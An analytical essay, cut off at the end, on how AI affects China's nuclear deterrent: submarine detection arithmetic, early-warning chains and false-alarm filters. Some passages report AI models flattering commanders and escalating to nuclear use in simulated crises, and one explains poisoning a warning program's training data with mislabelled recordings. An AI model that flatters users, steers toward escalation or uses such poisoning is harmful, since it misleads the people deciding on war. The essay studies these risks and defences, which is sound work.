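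Jia and Wang, who think AI barely affects nuclear stability, reply that a limited number of underwater drones can hardly locate and sink every missile submarine in the ocean. They also argue that AI can only process signals a sensor has received, so better software does not help when no signal arrives. Their example is a hypersonic missile that radar cannot detect, but the point also applies to a submarine too quiet for a microphone to pick up. They quote the Israeli analyst Amos Yadlin on the trade-offs that physics imposes on every weapon, such that a small, cheap drone will not also be fast, long-ranged and heavily armed.

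The two sides are partly talking about different places. Drones can guard a strait by forming a line across it, but to cover an ocean they have to be spread over its whole area. The number of drones needed in either case depends on how far away a microphone can pick up a submarine.

### What six decibels buys

Passive sonar listens without sending out any sound of its own. Engineers estimate whether it will detect a submarine with the passive sonar equation, which adds and subtracts quantities in decibels. Ten decibels means ten times the acoustic power, 20 means a hundred times, and 6 means about four times. The equation is:

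signal excess = source level − transmission loss − background noise + array gain − detection threshold

The source level is the noise the submarine makes. Transmission loss is how much the sound weakens on its way to the microphone. Background noise comes from waves, ships and animals. Array gain is the improvement from combining many microphones to focus on sound from one direction, and the detection threshold is how far the sound must stand out for the system to detect it. The sonar can detect the submarine when the result is zero or more.

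In the simplest case, called spherical spreading, sound travels outwards equally in all directions, and the transmission loss at r metres is 20 log₁₀ r decibels. Suppose a submarine has a source level of 120 decibels, the background noise is 70, the array gain is 15 and the detection threshold is 5. The system can then tolerate a transmission loss of 120 − 70 + 15 − 5 = 60 decibels, which corresponds to a range of 1,000 metres. If AI can recognize the submarine's sound when it is 6 decibels fainter, the tolerable loss rises to 66 decibels and the range to 1,995 metres, about twice as far, so one detector covers about four times the area.

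Software can achieve such gains because a submarine's machinery produces steady tones, and a program can detect a faint pattern that a tired operator would miss. The program has to be trained on recordings, and navies that have followed Chinese submarines for years presumably have many.

In shallow water, sound can stay trapped between the surface and the seabed and weaken more slowly with distance. Under the ideal formula for this loss, 10 log₁₀ r, a gain of 6 decibels would quadruple the detection range. The actual benefit is usually smaller and much harder to predict, because seabeds absorb and scatter sound and shallow coastal seas are full of ship noise.

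A submarine's noise matters more than the software used to find it. If "a hundred times louder" refers to acoustic power, the first Type 094s were 20 decibels noisier than the quietest American and Russian submarines. Under spherical spreading, the same microphone could detect them ten times as far away. Some experts think the planned Type 096 could be as quiet as Russia's latest missile submarines, and the *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that Russia was helping China with quieter propulsion. A reduction of 20 decibels would cut the detection range to a tenth. Even if AI then doubled that range, it would be only a fifth of the range against the first Type 094s without AI. But in 2024 the Pentagon still expected construction of the Type 096 to begin "soon", and China is building more Type 094s.

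### Filling a sea and closing a strait

The same example gives a rough idea of how many detectors a navy would need. The South China Sea covers about 3.5 million square kilometres, and the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, is about 250 kilometres wide.

| Submarine and processing | Detection range | Detectors to fill the South China Sea | Detectors to close the Luzon Strait |
|---|---|---|---|
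| Quiet submarine, ordinary processing | 1 km | 1.1 million | 125 |
| Quiet submarine, 6 decibels gained | 2 km | 280,000 | 63 |
| Early Type 094, ordinary processing | 10 km | 11,100 | 13 |
| Early Type 094, 6 decibels gained | 20 km | 2,800 | 7 |

These are minimum figures, because circles that only touch leave gaps between them, and drones break down and need replacing. Real ranges also vary with depth, season and weather. But the differences between the rows are so large that better estimates would probably not change the pattern.

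Jia and Wang are clearly right about quiet submarines in the open sea. Nobody is going to deploy hundreds of thousands of drones, and the Pacific is more than forty times the size of the South China Sea. Their reply is much weaker for the submarines China actually has. Covering a sea with a few thousand detectors would be expensive but imaginable, and a few dozen, including plenty of spares, would be enough to watch a strait. AI helps with both tasks, though it cannot remove the need for large numbers. Doubling each detector's range halves the number needed across a strait and cuts the number needed to cover a sea to a quarter.

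China would try to counter the detectors. It could remove drones near its own coast or send noisy decoys through a strait. In a war, it could attack the ships that replace lost drones.

### Keeping up with a submarine

Detecting a passing submarine is easier than following it. Water resistance rises roughly with the square of speed, so a drone that goes four times as fast uses about sixteen times as much energy for each kilometre. A battery that carries a drone 1,000 kilometres at 5 kilometres an hour would carry it about 63 kilometres at 20, and would be empty in just over three hours. A nuclear-powered submarine can keep up that speed for weeks. Designers could fit a larger battery or an engine, but the drone would cost more and probably make more noise.

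A submarine that speeds up to escape also gets louder, so other microphones may detect it. Drones could therefore take turns tracking it, each handing over to the next. To do this they have to communicate, and radio hardly works under water. A drone can surface to transmit, but this takes time and it may lose contact with the submarine. It can also send a message by sound, but this is slow and may alert the submarine.

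AI helps most with this last difficulty. A drone that can tell a submarine from a fishing boat and decide whether to follow it without instructions needs to send far fewer messages. AI can also predict where the submarine will go and place the next drone ahead of it. But AI does not change how poorly radio travels through seawater or how much energy a battery holds.

### Wu Riqiang on submarines near the coast

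Drones in the straits would be less of a threat to China's submarines if China never intended to send them through. Kristensen and colleagues expect that in a war China would keep the submarines inside a "bastion", a protected area in the South China Sea or the Bohai Sea. Surface warships and aircraft already accompany them in the South China Sea. Stefanick explains that submarines that are too easy to detect cannot rely on the size of the ocean to hide them, so their owner has to make hunting them dangerous.

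Several years before Chinese writers began to worry about AI, Wu Riqiang's *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces* (2011) concluded that the Type 094 submarine was noisy and vulnerable even in shallow water, and that China urgently needed to make it quieter. This is the most serious Chinese assessment of the problem, and it does not depend on AI. It predates the quieter Type 094s, so it may be too pessimistic about the present fleet.

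Wu then considered the three layers of American interceptors that missiles fired from Chinese coastal waters would face. Ships near China would fire first, followed by the ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California, and then by ships near the American coast. If, for illustration, each layer stopped half the missiles that reached it, only one in eight would get through, and a submarine that fired all 12 of its missiles would land one or two. A bastion therefore protects the submarine but leaves its missiles exposed to interception, because the defender knows roughly where they will come from.

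Another drawback of the Bohai Sea is its average depth of less than 20 metres, which leaves a large submarine little room to dive. The shallow water would also make it hard for an American submarine to enter. To protect its submarines there, China would rely more on its navy and air force than on hiding them, so AI that finds submarines would matter less than the ability to attack them once found.

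### The newest technical assessments

*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) reviews quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. It finds that only AI applied to passive sonar offers a real, though incremental, improvement in detection. Sanchez judges that none of these technologies poses a meaningful near-term threat to submarine forces that are survivable today.

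That conclusion is more reassuring for the United States than for China. If Wu was right about the early Type 094, part of China's fleet was already not survivable, and a modest gain in sonar makes its position worse. Sanchez's findings count strongly against the idea that AI will suddenly expose quiet submarines, but they are much less informative about noisy ones that leave port within view of American allies.

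Other specialists expect larger changes. *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 study from the Australian National University, looked ahead to the 2050s and warned in its subtitle that the task of avoiding detection "may be insuperable". A September 2025 article published by City St George's, University of London, predicts that networks of intelligent machines will make even the quietest submarines harder to hide. It points to radar satellites that scan the surface for ripples and temperature differences, and to magnetometers, which measure how a submarine's steel disturbs the Earth's magnetic field.

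Magnetometers have worked only at low altitude and short range because a submarine's magnetic disturbance weakens with roughly the cube of distance. An instrument has to be eight times as sensitive to detect a submarine twice as far away. AI can filter out some of the interference from the aircraft and the seabed, but it cannot change how quickly the signal weakens. China has also prepared for this kind of search. An older Jamestown Foundation study identified a probable magnetic silencing facility, which reduces a submarine's magnetic field, at the Hainan base.

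The forecasts are partly compatible, because Sanchez is writing about the near term and the Australian study covers submarines that will still be in service in 30 years. Sanchez's estimate is more useful for China's decisions this decade, but a government designing a submarine to last until the 2060s also has to take the Australian forecast seriously.

### China as the hunter

Chinese writers also see an opportunity to hunt American submarines, which carry a large share of the US nuclear force. In Richter's account, China could deploy the cheap drones itself. Yuan quotes a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article by Bresnick and two colleagues, which reported that Beijing has already placed advanced sensors in the oceans and in space to monitor undersea activity, with the eventual goal of tracking American submarines around the globe.

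China is also working on the software. In August 2025 the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute published a study of an AI system for hunting submarines. The South China Morning Post reported that the system combines data from several kinds of sensor, including sonar buoys dropped by helicopters, and decides in real time how to search. According to the study, it could reduce a submarine's chance of escape to 5 per cent.

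The German broadcaster DW suggested that the study might belong to a tradition of psychological warfare, in which a country advertises its technology to make opponents feel powerless. Army Recognition's *China claims artificial intelligence breakthrough threatening the stealth of US nuclear submarines* noted that the system's performance outside controlled experiments is uncertain. Even if the 95 per cent figure were accurate, it would apply only when the helicopters were searching the right area. If there were a one-in-ten chance that the submarine was there, the search would succeed 9.5 per cent of the time.

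Finding the right area to search is much harder for China than for the United States. American missile submarines leave from American ports, thousands of kilometres from any Chinese base, and can fire from the open ocean. They also count as quiet submarines in the sonar example. The sensors would probably be more useful to China nearer home, against American attack submarines trying to enter a bastion. A network that made those submarines easier to find would help protect China's deterrent without threatening America's, although Washington could not be sure that China wouldn't go on to hunt American missile submarines too.

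### Drones with two possible targets

Underwater drones could cause a crisis even if they never found a missile submarine. Jia and Wang are confident in China's deterrent, but they quote a warning about this from the Chinese experts Tong Zhao and Li Bin. The same drones threaten both missile submarines and attack submarines, which carry conventional weapons and hunt ships. If the United States sent drones after China's attack submarines, Beijing might conclude that its nuclear force was the target and respond strongly. Washington could then see that response as a provocation. AI could make this misunderstanding more likely, because Chinese officers could not read the drones' instructions and the drones might confuse the two types of submarine.

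Chinese experts have long seen their missile submarines as defensive and good for stability, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018). But a submarine can retaliate promptly only if it already has nuclear warheads on board. Carnegie's *Tides of Change* (2018) warns that routine patrols may therefore lead Beijing to stop keeping its nuclear weapons at low alert in peacetime. It also finds it unclear how reliable China's communications with the submarines are and how Beijing judges the risk of foreign interference with them. If headquarters lost contact with a submarine during a crisis, it might not know whether a radio had failed or a drone had found the submarine.

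## The view that AI can strengthen China's own warning and command

Some Chinese authors think AI could help headquarters interpret both such silences and alarms. Under launch on warning, leaders would have minutes to decide whether an attack was real, and they would have more data than a team of officers could read in that time. These authors want software to read the data first. Their critics think the software would add errors that nobody could catch before China launched its missiles.

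### What the supporters propose

The basic argument, set out in Richter's 2025 survey for the Jamestown Foundation, is that too much information about an enemy's actions may overwhelm commanders, and that AI could screen the data, improve its quality and separate false warnings from real ones. This would give leaders more time to respond. Writers in the *Journal of Intelligence* added in 2021 that AI could also suggest responses to nuclear and non-nuclear threats.

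Some civilian scholars think this could make nuclear rivals safer. Saalman (2026) describes two examples in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued in a 2018 report for Tsinghua CISS that countries that distrust each other have to guess at each other's intentions, and that better reconnaissance would give their leaders more credible information. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University wrote in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgment.

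But Chen and Zhu also warn that AI could increase the pressure to strike first, and Yuan cites Zhang's article for the danger that AI will leave less time for decisions and produce wrong assessments from poor data. Many Chinese authors recommend AI for warning and list the ways it could fail in the same article, so they don't divide neatly into supporters and opponents.

Yuan draws on a 2022 article by Han Hongtao in *National Defense Technology* to separate three uses of AI that affect nuclear weapons: in nuclear command, including early warning; in making weapons more autonomous; and in conventional systems that share equipment with nuclear ones. The supporters' case is mostly about nuclear command.

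PLA writing on conventional war is more enthusiastic. PLA Daily's essay *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026) describes AI as strengthening every stage of combat. In August 2026 the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported on an article in *China Military Science* by the major general who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University. He wanted algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. An officer who wants this for a land battle may not want it for nuclear weapons, so such articles are weak evidence about nuclear command.

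### Missed attacks and false alarms

A warning system can fail by missing a real attack or by reporting one that isn't happening. A country with few missiles has particular reason to fear a missed attack, because it could lose most of them before it responded. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, cite a 2018 analysis of 904 technical Chinese writings on AI, which found that the main worry was missed attacks. American military analysts worried more about false alarms. Kania (2019), in *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, notes that China also has less historical experience of false alarms than the United States and Russia.

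PLA textbooks emphasize speed. The 2015 edition of the National Defense University's *The Science of Military Strategy* calls rapid response "a prerequisite for second strikes". Richter and Tom found very little about false alarms in the 2020 edition. They also report that in November 2025 the university praised the director of a research office in the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, for removing security measures that slowed command.

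According to Kania, the Academy of Military Science's 2013 textbook treats a faster counterattack as compatible with no first use, because the enemy would already have launched. That reasoning holds only if the warning is correct. If China launched because of a false alarm, it would be the first to use nuclear weapons, even if its leaders believed they were retaliating.

Some Chinese authors do take false alarms seriously. The 2021 *PLA Daily* essay that warned about drone swarms also used false alarms from 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. In 1980 a faulty computer chip made American warning screens show Soviet missiles that did not exist. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel at Tsinghua CISS, wrote in 2024 that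 false alarms would become more likely if the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. He was criticizing American policy, but Richter and Tom think he may also have meant China's.

### One alarm from sensor to leader

An intercontinental missile launched from North America would take about 30 minutes to reach China. Saalman draws on a 2024 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American research centre, to describe the likely chain of command if a Chinese satellite detected what looked like such a launch. Joint theatre command posts collect and analyse the sensor data, and the Joint Operations Command Centre in Beijing makes command decisions. In a nuclear campaign, the Central Military Commission would probably send the launch order straight to the missile units.

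The times in this example are illustrative, and the uses of AI are possibilities that Chinese authors discuss, not a description of equipment in service:

| Minute | Event | Where AI would enter | What a person could still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of a rocket | Distinguishes a missile from sunlight, a fire or a space launch | The original image, and whether another satellite sees the same thing |
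| 3 | A command post combines the report with other data | Merges the data into one track with a probability | Which sensors the probability depends on, if the screen shows them separately |
| 6 | Officers brief the leaders | Summarizes the attack and estimates its targets | Whether an attack makes political sense, and what Washington says on the telephone |
| 10 | Leaders discuss a response | Lists options and simulates their results | Which options are missing, including waiting |
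| 20 | Radar detects the approaching warheads | Separates warheads from decoys and debris | Whether the radar and the satellites report the same number of missiles |
| 22 | Last moment to order a launch | Nothing, if people make the decision | Whether the order is genuine |
| 30 | The warheads land | | |

The radar report comes late because the curve of the Earth hides the warheads, and better software can't change that. If the radar first detects a warhead 4,000 kilometres away, travelling at seven kilometres a second, it will land in about nine and a half minutes. Leaders who insist on confirmation from both satellite and radar would have two minutes left to decide, while leaders who trust the satellite could decide at any time in the previous 19 minutes.

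AI could still help by finishing the analysis before the radar report arrives, so that the leaders can spend those two minutes deciding. A missile fired from a nearby submarine would leave much less time, about 14 minutes in Li Bin's example. China could fire only missiles that already carried warheads, which in peacetime probably means at most those in some of the silos.

The leaders could also wait for the explosions and retaliate with whatever weapons survived, as China long planned to do. The value of a faster warning system therefore depends on how much they trust their missiles to survive. Leaders who are sure of a second strike can wait when an alarm is doubtful.

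### How much a better filter helps

The claim that AI can separate false alarms from real attacks is the most important part of the supporters' case, and a calculation shows how much such a filter might achieve. Suppose a sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. In a calm year the chance of an attack on any given day might be one in a million, and in a severe crisis one in 1,000. The table compares this sensor with three alternatives:

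| Warning system | Days with a false alarm | Attacks missed | Chance that an alarm is real, calm year | Chance that an alarm is real, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| One sensor, with AI that removes nine false alarms in ten | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 91% |
| Two independent sensors, either of which can raise the alarm | 1 in 500 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 33% |
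| Two independent sensors that must agree | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2% | 49% | 99.9% |

In a calm year, 99 out of 100 alarms from even the improved sensor are false, because attacks are so rare. AI makes a much bigger difference in a crisis, but one alarm in eleven is still false. Requiring two sensors to agree does far more to prevent a mistaken launch, though it means missing slightly more attacks. A government that fears missed attacks above all will be tempted to let either sensor raise the alarm, which would double the number of false alarms compared with using one sensor.

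The American armed forces require two kinds of sensor, mainly infrared satellites and radar, to confirm an attack. Specialists call this "dual phenomenology". It helps prevent false alarms because sunlight that produces a false reading on a satellite won't normally produce one on radar. Richter and Tom think China now has the equipment to apply such a rule but probably hasn't adopted one.

This view is based partly on Chinese research into data fusion, which combines measurements from several sensors into one result. Researchers associated with the Korla missile test complex in Xinjiang have tried to use it to detect ballistic missiles faster and more automatically. Fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps working if one fails. But an officer who sees only a combined score of 96 per cent can't tell whether different kinds of sensor detected the missile or whether most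 of the score came from one satellite's high-confidence reading.

Fusion can also make the sensors fail together. If a fault in the shared software causes a false alarm on one day in 10,000, the system will raise false alarms a hundred times as often as two separate sensors that must agree. China could avoid this by giving each kind of sensor its own program and showing the leaders both results before combining them.

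Chinese engineers are also working on the sensors. One group proposed comparing several successive scans before raising an alarm, since random noise rarely follows a missile's path. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Richter and Tom infer that the PLA prefers technical remedies to rules that would slow a response. The inference is reasonable, but engineering journals would be full of technical remedies whatever the PLA preferred, and China would probably keep its launch rules secret.

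### Training for a war that has never happened

Engineers train a recognition program on examples, but none exist of a nuclear missile attack on China. They have recordings of missile tests, space launches, forest fires and sunlight on clouds, and they can simulate the rest. This shortage of data makes one Chinese author doubt AI in nuclear matters. Kania had already warned in 2019 that it could make false alarms more likely.

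The objection applies less to sensors than to judgments further up the chain. A rocket's exhaust looks much the same in a test as in a war, and China can observe many launches. There are far fewer examples of a large attack, in which hundreds of missiles rise together while the enemy jams radars and blinds satellites, and almost none from which a program could learn what an American president intends. A program that recognizes a single rocket very well could therefore still be very poor at judging whether the launch is the start of a war.

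Simulated data doesn't solve the problem. If engineers assume that an attack would begin with 200 missiles, the program may dismiss an attack that begins with three. The program will still score well in tests based on the same assumption.

### Poisoned data and staged signals

Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies published an article in April 2025 on how AI in nuclear command could lead to escalation. Yuan cites Zhang's warning that opponents or third parties could "contaminate" a system's training data, a technique engineers call data poisoning, so that the system misclassifies its inputs.

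Suppose engineers train a warning program on 10,000 recordings of heat sources. An intruder adds 50 recordings of missile exhaust with an unusual flicker and labels them as oil fires. The program may pass every test, because none contains that flicker, and then ignore real missiles that have it. The 50 bad recordings would be hard to find afterwards, but engineers can guard against such tampering by controlling who handles the data and training a second program on a separate collection.

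An enemy can also deceive a program without touching its training data, by feeding it selective signals, as the 2021 *PLA Daily* essay warned. Richter calls this data poisoning too, but it needs a different defence, because guarding the training data doesn't stop an enemy from staging what the sensors see.

The United States would have little reason to make China believe that missiles were on their way, since China might retaliate. If the United States planned an attack, it would want China's warning system to give no warning. A terrorist group or a third country that wanted a war would try to cause a false alarm. Chinese officers who worry mainly about American tampering may therefore make their system more sensitive, which would make it easier for a third party to set off.

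Forged evidence could also distort the briefing. Richter describes a Chinese warning that someone might leak fake recordings of a country's leaders to another country's intelligence service. A fake recording of an American president ordering an attack could make a doubtful satellite alarm look convincing. If software had factored the recording into an overall probability of attack, officers might not realize how much that estimate depended on it.

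### Errors without reasons

Yuan draws four risks from a December 2024 article by Yang Zhirui on AI in nuclear weapons systems and a 2025 article by Lu Chuanying. AI may make errors that nobody can predict or explain, less time to decide may lead to miscalculation, leaders may escalate because they relied on analysis of corrupted data, and autonomous weapons bring their own dangers. Yuan concludes that Chinese analysts still have fairly little trust in AI for nuclear command and want people to remain central to it.

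Unexplained errors are especially dangerous in a warning system because officers have to correct them within minutes. In 1983 Petrov doubted the warning because the system reported only five missiles, and he thought an American attack would involve many more. An officer given only a probability has no such detail to question. A useful program would have to show its evidence, such as the number of missiles, the launch sites and the sensors that had not detected anything.

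Saalman reports that Lu, a former head of a research centre on cyberspace governance, also worries that people will doubt an opaque system in an emergency. Leaders could regularly test officers with simulated attacks and false alarms to discourage both distrust and blind acceptance, but the officers would know that these were exercises.

### Officers who defer and programs that flatter

An officer who is able to check the AI's output may still not do so. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, describe automation bias as deference that replaces judgment. They also argue that commanders develop intuition through practice and lose it when AI does the work. That loss matters for most of the checks in the example, because an officer who has spent ten years reading the program's summaries may no longer be able to interpret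 the satellite image.

*PLA Daily* warned about a different weakness on 9 June 2026, calling sycophancy a "severe threat" to military operations, according to *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026). Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is plainly wrong. The newspaper attributed it to how developers train models, including the use of human feedback. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so a model trained on their ratings learns to agree.

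According to the article, a sycophantic model could strengthen a commander's prejudices, distort assessments to support a choice already made and ignore the alternatives. The article listed command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming among the activities at risk. It did not deal specifically with nuclear weapons, and its warning applies mainly to generative models that answer questions. A program that classifies infrared images does not respond to a user's opinions, so the danger would arise when officers discussed the program's alarm with a chatbot or asked the chatbot for options.

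Suppose an officer puts the chance of an attack at 50 per cent and asks a model, "These look like missiles, don't they?" If the model would answer yes in 95 per cent of real attacks and 80 per cent of false alarms, a yes should raise the officer's estimate only to 54 per cent. An officer who treats the answer as independent confirmation will become far more certain than that. The officer could get a more useful answer by asking a neutral question, or by having a colleague ask the model for the best evidence that the alarm is false.

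Sycophancy would be dangerous even if officers were careful not to defer to machines. A commander who overrules a program's first answer may feel independent, but the program may then change its answer to match the commander's view. Staff officers also flatter their superiors, and in a strict hierarchy a well-designed program might contradict a commander more readily than a major would. But staff officers vary, while copies of the same model are likely to produce the same kind of flattering answers for every commander.

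Generative models may also skew the options they offer leaders toward escalation. Saalman describes research outside China which found that language models tended to escalate in fast, high-pressure scenarios, partly because their training texts contain more about how conflicts grow than about how they calm down. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) mentions a King's College London study in which models turned to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. Simulations in which the model decides are an imperfect guide to what it would advise a human leader. But a leader with two minutes left to decide would probably choose from the options the model listed, and waiting might not be near the top.

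*PLA Daily* has for years assured readers that AI will not replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that this assurance may no longer hold. In nuclear warning, commanders could keep their formal authority but lose much of their influence, because software would choose what they see. The 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden on human control covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, which comes after the warning stage.

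### What China has and what authors propose

There is still little public evidence that China uses AI in nuclear warning or command. Kania found no clear evidence of it in 2019, and Yuan wrote in 2026 that information on the subject was hard to come by. Most of what researchers have found concerns equipment that could support nuclear command, or AI that the PLA uses for other work:

| System or idea | What sources report | Status |
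|---|---|---|
| Warning radars and infrared satellites | The Pentagon believes China uses them to detect missiles in time for a counterstrike | In service, but any role for AI is unknown |
| Missile-warning network from China Electronics Technology Group | The company displayed it at a 2018 air show and advertised its ability to combine data from many sources | Advertised, with few technical details |
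| EverSec platform | The PLA ordered an AI system for "early warning" in 2020 | A contract, but for cyber threats, not missiles |
| Prediction of hypersonic missiles' paths | The Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on this with AI | Research |
| Ernie Bot and Spark, two commercial chatbots | PLA researchers used them to teach an experimental military AI about human opponents | Experiment |
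| DeepSeek's models | The PLA uses them for non-combat support | In use, but not for nuclear command as far as anyone has shown |
| AI that proposes responses to a nuclear attack | Chinese authors discussed it in 2021 | Proposal |

In a passage on AI in nuclear and related systems, the executive summary of Saalman's study states that China has integrated decision-making and situational awareness into radars and early-warning platforms. The detailed chapter supports this mainly with contracts, research projects and statements about what AI could or may do, and Saalman acknowledges that the exact role of AI in these systems is not always clear. The evidence supports the view that China is developing relevant technology, but not that AI already helps its leaders judge a nuclear alarm.

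Richter and Tom also say they can't be highly confident that China lacks a two-sensor rule, and they list the evidence that would change their minds. It includes PLA texts showing that officers use fused data only as advice and also check each sensor separately, engineers describing separate programs for satellites and radars, and Chinese leaders beginning to discuss the political risk of false alarms. Richter and Tom found little of this evidence, but a government as secretive as China's could have a strict rule without publishing any of it.

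They are more confident that China would not automate retaliation. They also doubt that it would launch on warning of an attack by cruise missiles or stealth aircraft, which give off much less heat than a ballistic missile and do not follow a predictable path. A cruise missile may also carry either a nuclear or conventional warhead. PLA writings treat detecting these weapons mainly as a task for air and missile defence, where acting on a false alarm wastes an interceptor instead of starting a nuclear war.

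## Whether these fears shape China's nuclear policy

If Chinese leaders share the fears in the AI literature, those fears should affect the weapons they buy and how they behave in a crisis. China has more than doubled its nuclear arsenal since 2019 and is preparing at least part of it for faster launch. A government might do this because it feared losing its deterrent, wanted more respect from the United States, or wanted an arsenal as large as the American one. Each of these explanations has supporters, but AI is not a major factor in any of them.

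### A force built for a different enemy

In *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026), Hui Zhang draws on Chinese-language sources to argue that China is expanding its nuclear force mainly because it fears for the survival of its missiles. According to Zhang, China's leaders have always sized their force against whichever country they considered the main enemy. After border clashes in 1969, that enemy was the Soviet Union. By the 1980s China could hit back at Soviet cities. Its leaders judged this sufficient and stopped expanding their force and producing uranium and plutonium for warheads. China could barely have retaliated against the United States, but the two countries were then almost allies. As late as 2019, most of China's roughly 290 warheads were on missiles that could not reach the continental United States.

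After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as its main enemy, and the leadership decided the scale of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. On this reading, China still wanted a reliable ability to strike back, but now against an opponent with missile defences and a large counterforce arsenal. Zhang expects the force's final size to depend heavily on which defences and counterforce weapons Washington builds.

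### Weapons as a source of respect

In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, Tong Zhao (2024) doubts that American weapons explain the speed or scale of China's nuclear expansion. Zhao thinks Xi expects Washington to resist China's rise whatever China does, and hopes a bigger arsenal will make Washington more cautious and more willing to accept China as an equal. Some of the evidence comes from a 2014 article by Sun Mingfu, a professor at the missile force's command college, about a meeting Xi held with missile officers in 2012. According to Sun, Xi spoke of the role of nuclear weapons in political, diplomatic and military struggles, in that order. In 2016 Xi called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of China's great-power status.

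Zhao first argues that the technical explanation does not fit the timing of China's buildup. China did not expand its arsenal much after Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, or after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences, in 2002. American capabilities have improved gradually since then, yet China built three silo fields almost simultaneously. Zhang's history explains China's restraint after 1983, when it was arming against Moscow, but explains its restraint after 2002 less well, unless Chinese leaders needed another decade to decide who their main enemy was. China was also much poorer on both occasions.

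Zhao also considers silos a poor answer to missile defences, because manoeuvring warheads, better decoys or attacks from directions that American radars cover badly would be more cost-effective. Russia has concentrated on new delivery systems of this kind, but China has worked on them too. In July 2021, according to Kristensen and colleagues, it tested a glide vehicle that travelled about 40,000 kilometres around the world and came close to its target. Silos also make a disarming strike harder, as Zhao acknowledges. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each of the 350 new silos would need 700, almost a fifth of the American stockpile, which Breaking Defense (2025) puts at around 3,700, and some of the silos may be empty.

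Zhao also treats Beijing's silence as a clue. A government responding to American weapons would have had good reason to say so, but state media dismissed the silos as windmills. The secrecy is a problem for Zhao's theory too, since an arsenal cannot impress people who don't know about it. Zhao answers that Beijing expected American satellites to find the silos, and denied the build-up in public to gain time and deflect foreign pressure. The silence has since ended, at least in part. Jutarnji list's *Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (2026), a Croatian newspaper report from September, describes Beijing's first acknowledgement of what the silos hold, with an emphasis on second strike.

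The two explanations overlap. Li Bin has long argued that a sense of nuclear superiority emboldens Washington in general, and that China's traditional policy was partly meant to prevent this. If so, a force that could clearly survive an attack would also have political value. Zhao similarly argues, in an essay for *China Books Review* that Semafor summarized, that the build-up came largely from a belief that apparent Chinese weakness was inviting American assertiveness.

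The clearest difference between seeking survivability and seeking respect is when China would stop its nuclear buildup. Leaders who want survivability can stop once enough missiles would survive an attack, while leaders who want respect have to wait for Washington to change its attitude, which more warheads may make worse.

### The American reading

Senior American officials, including a former head of the command responsible for US nuclear forces, have suggested that China wants an arsenal equal to the American one, or even superior in some areas. Ellis (2025), in *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*, focuses more on the arsenal's purpose, and thinks China is probably preparing to fight a regional nuclear war so that it can coerce its neighbours and keep the United States out of a conflict over Taiwan. Ellis argues that China managed with a small force when the American and Russian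 arsenals were much larger, so defence alone cannot explain a bigger one now. Zhang would reply that the small force was never an adequate deterrent against the United States. Wu Riqiang's finding that Chinese retaliation was "far from assured" supports that reply.

Parity would take China decades. From 2019 to 2026 it added about 47 warheads a year, and at that pace it would need some 65 years to reach 3,700. If it grows fast enough to meet the Pentagon's forecast of 1,000 warheads by 2030, and then maintains that faster rate, it would reach 3,700 in the late 2050s. It would also need more plutonium. Kristensen and colleagues think existing stocks could support about 1,000 warheads. By one estimate, two reactors that China describes as civilian could together produce more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 80 warheads at four kilograms each. Zhang thinks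 these materials are a weaker constraint than many analysts assume, but still considers parity impossible.

The recent record of American forecasts gives some support to both sides. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider 2026) quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, as saying in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate". That December, however, the Pentagon reported a "slower rate of production" for 2024 and did not repeat its forecast of 1,500 warheads by 2035. The omission may mean little, because *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda 2026) explains that the latest report is shorter because it now concentrates on new information.

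Some officials say that comparing numbers misses the point. Lieutenant General Thomas Bussiere said in 2021 that "we don't approach it from purely a numbers game" and stressed the readiness of the forces in the field. This makes the claim about parity harder to test. If parity means having missiles on land, at sea and on aircraft, with satellites to warn of an attack, China is approaching it, but a country that wanted only a secure second strike could build the same systems.

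Almost all Chinese authors deny that China wants parity. CNA found that most of them describe China as a "medium" nuclear power, which does not need to match the "great" ones as long as both sides remain vulnerable. In 2020 Hu Xijin, then editor of the nationalist *Global Times*, called for an arsenal that would leave the United States no chance of winning a nuclear war. Yang Chengjun, a retired missile-force researcher, publicly criticized the online agitation that followed, and Hu later dismissed the idea that China could match Russia's arsenal.

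### The explanations against the record

The explanations imply different forces, although their supporters do not always spell out the predictions:

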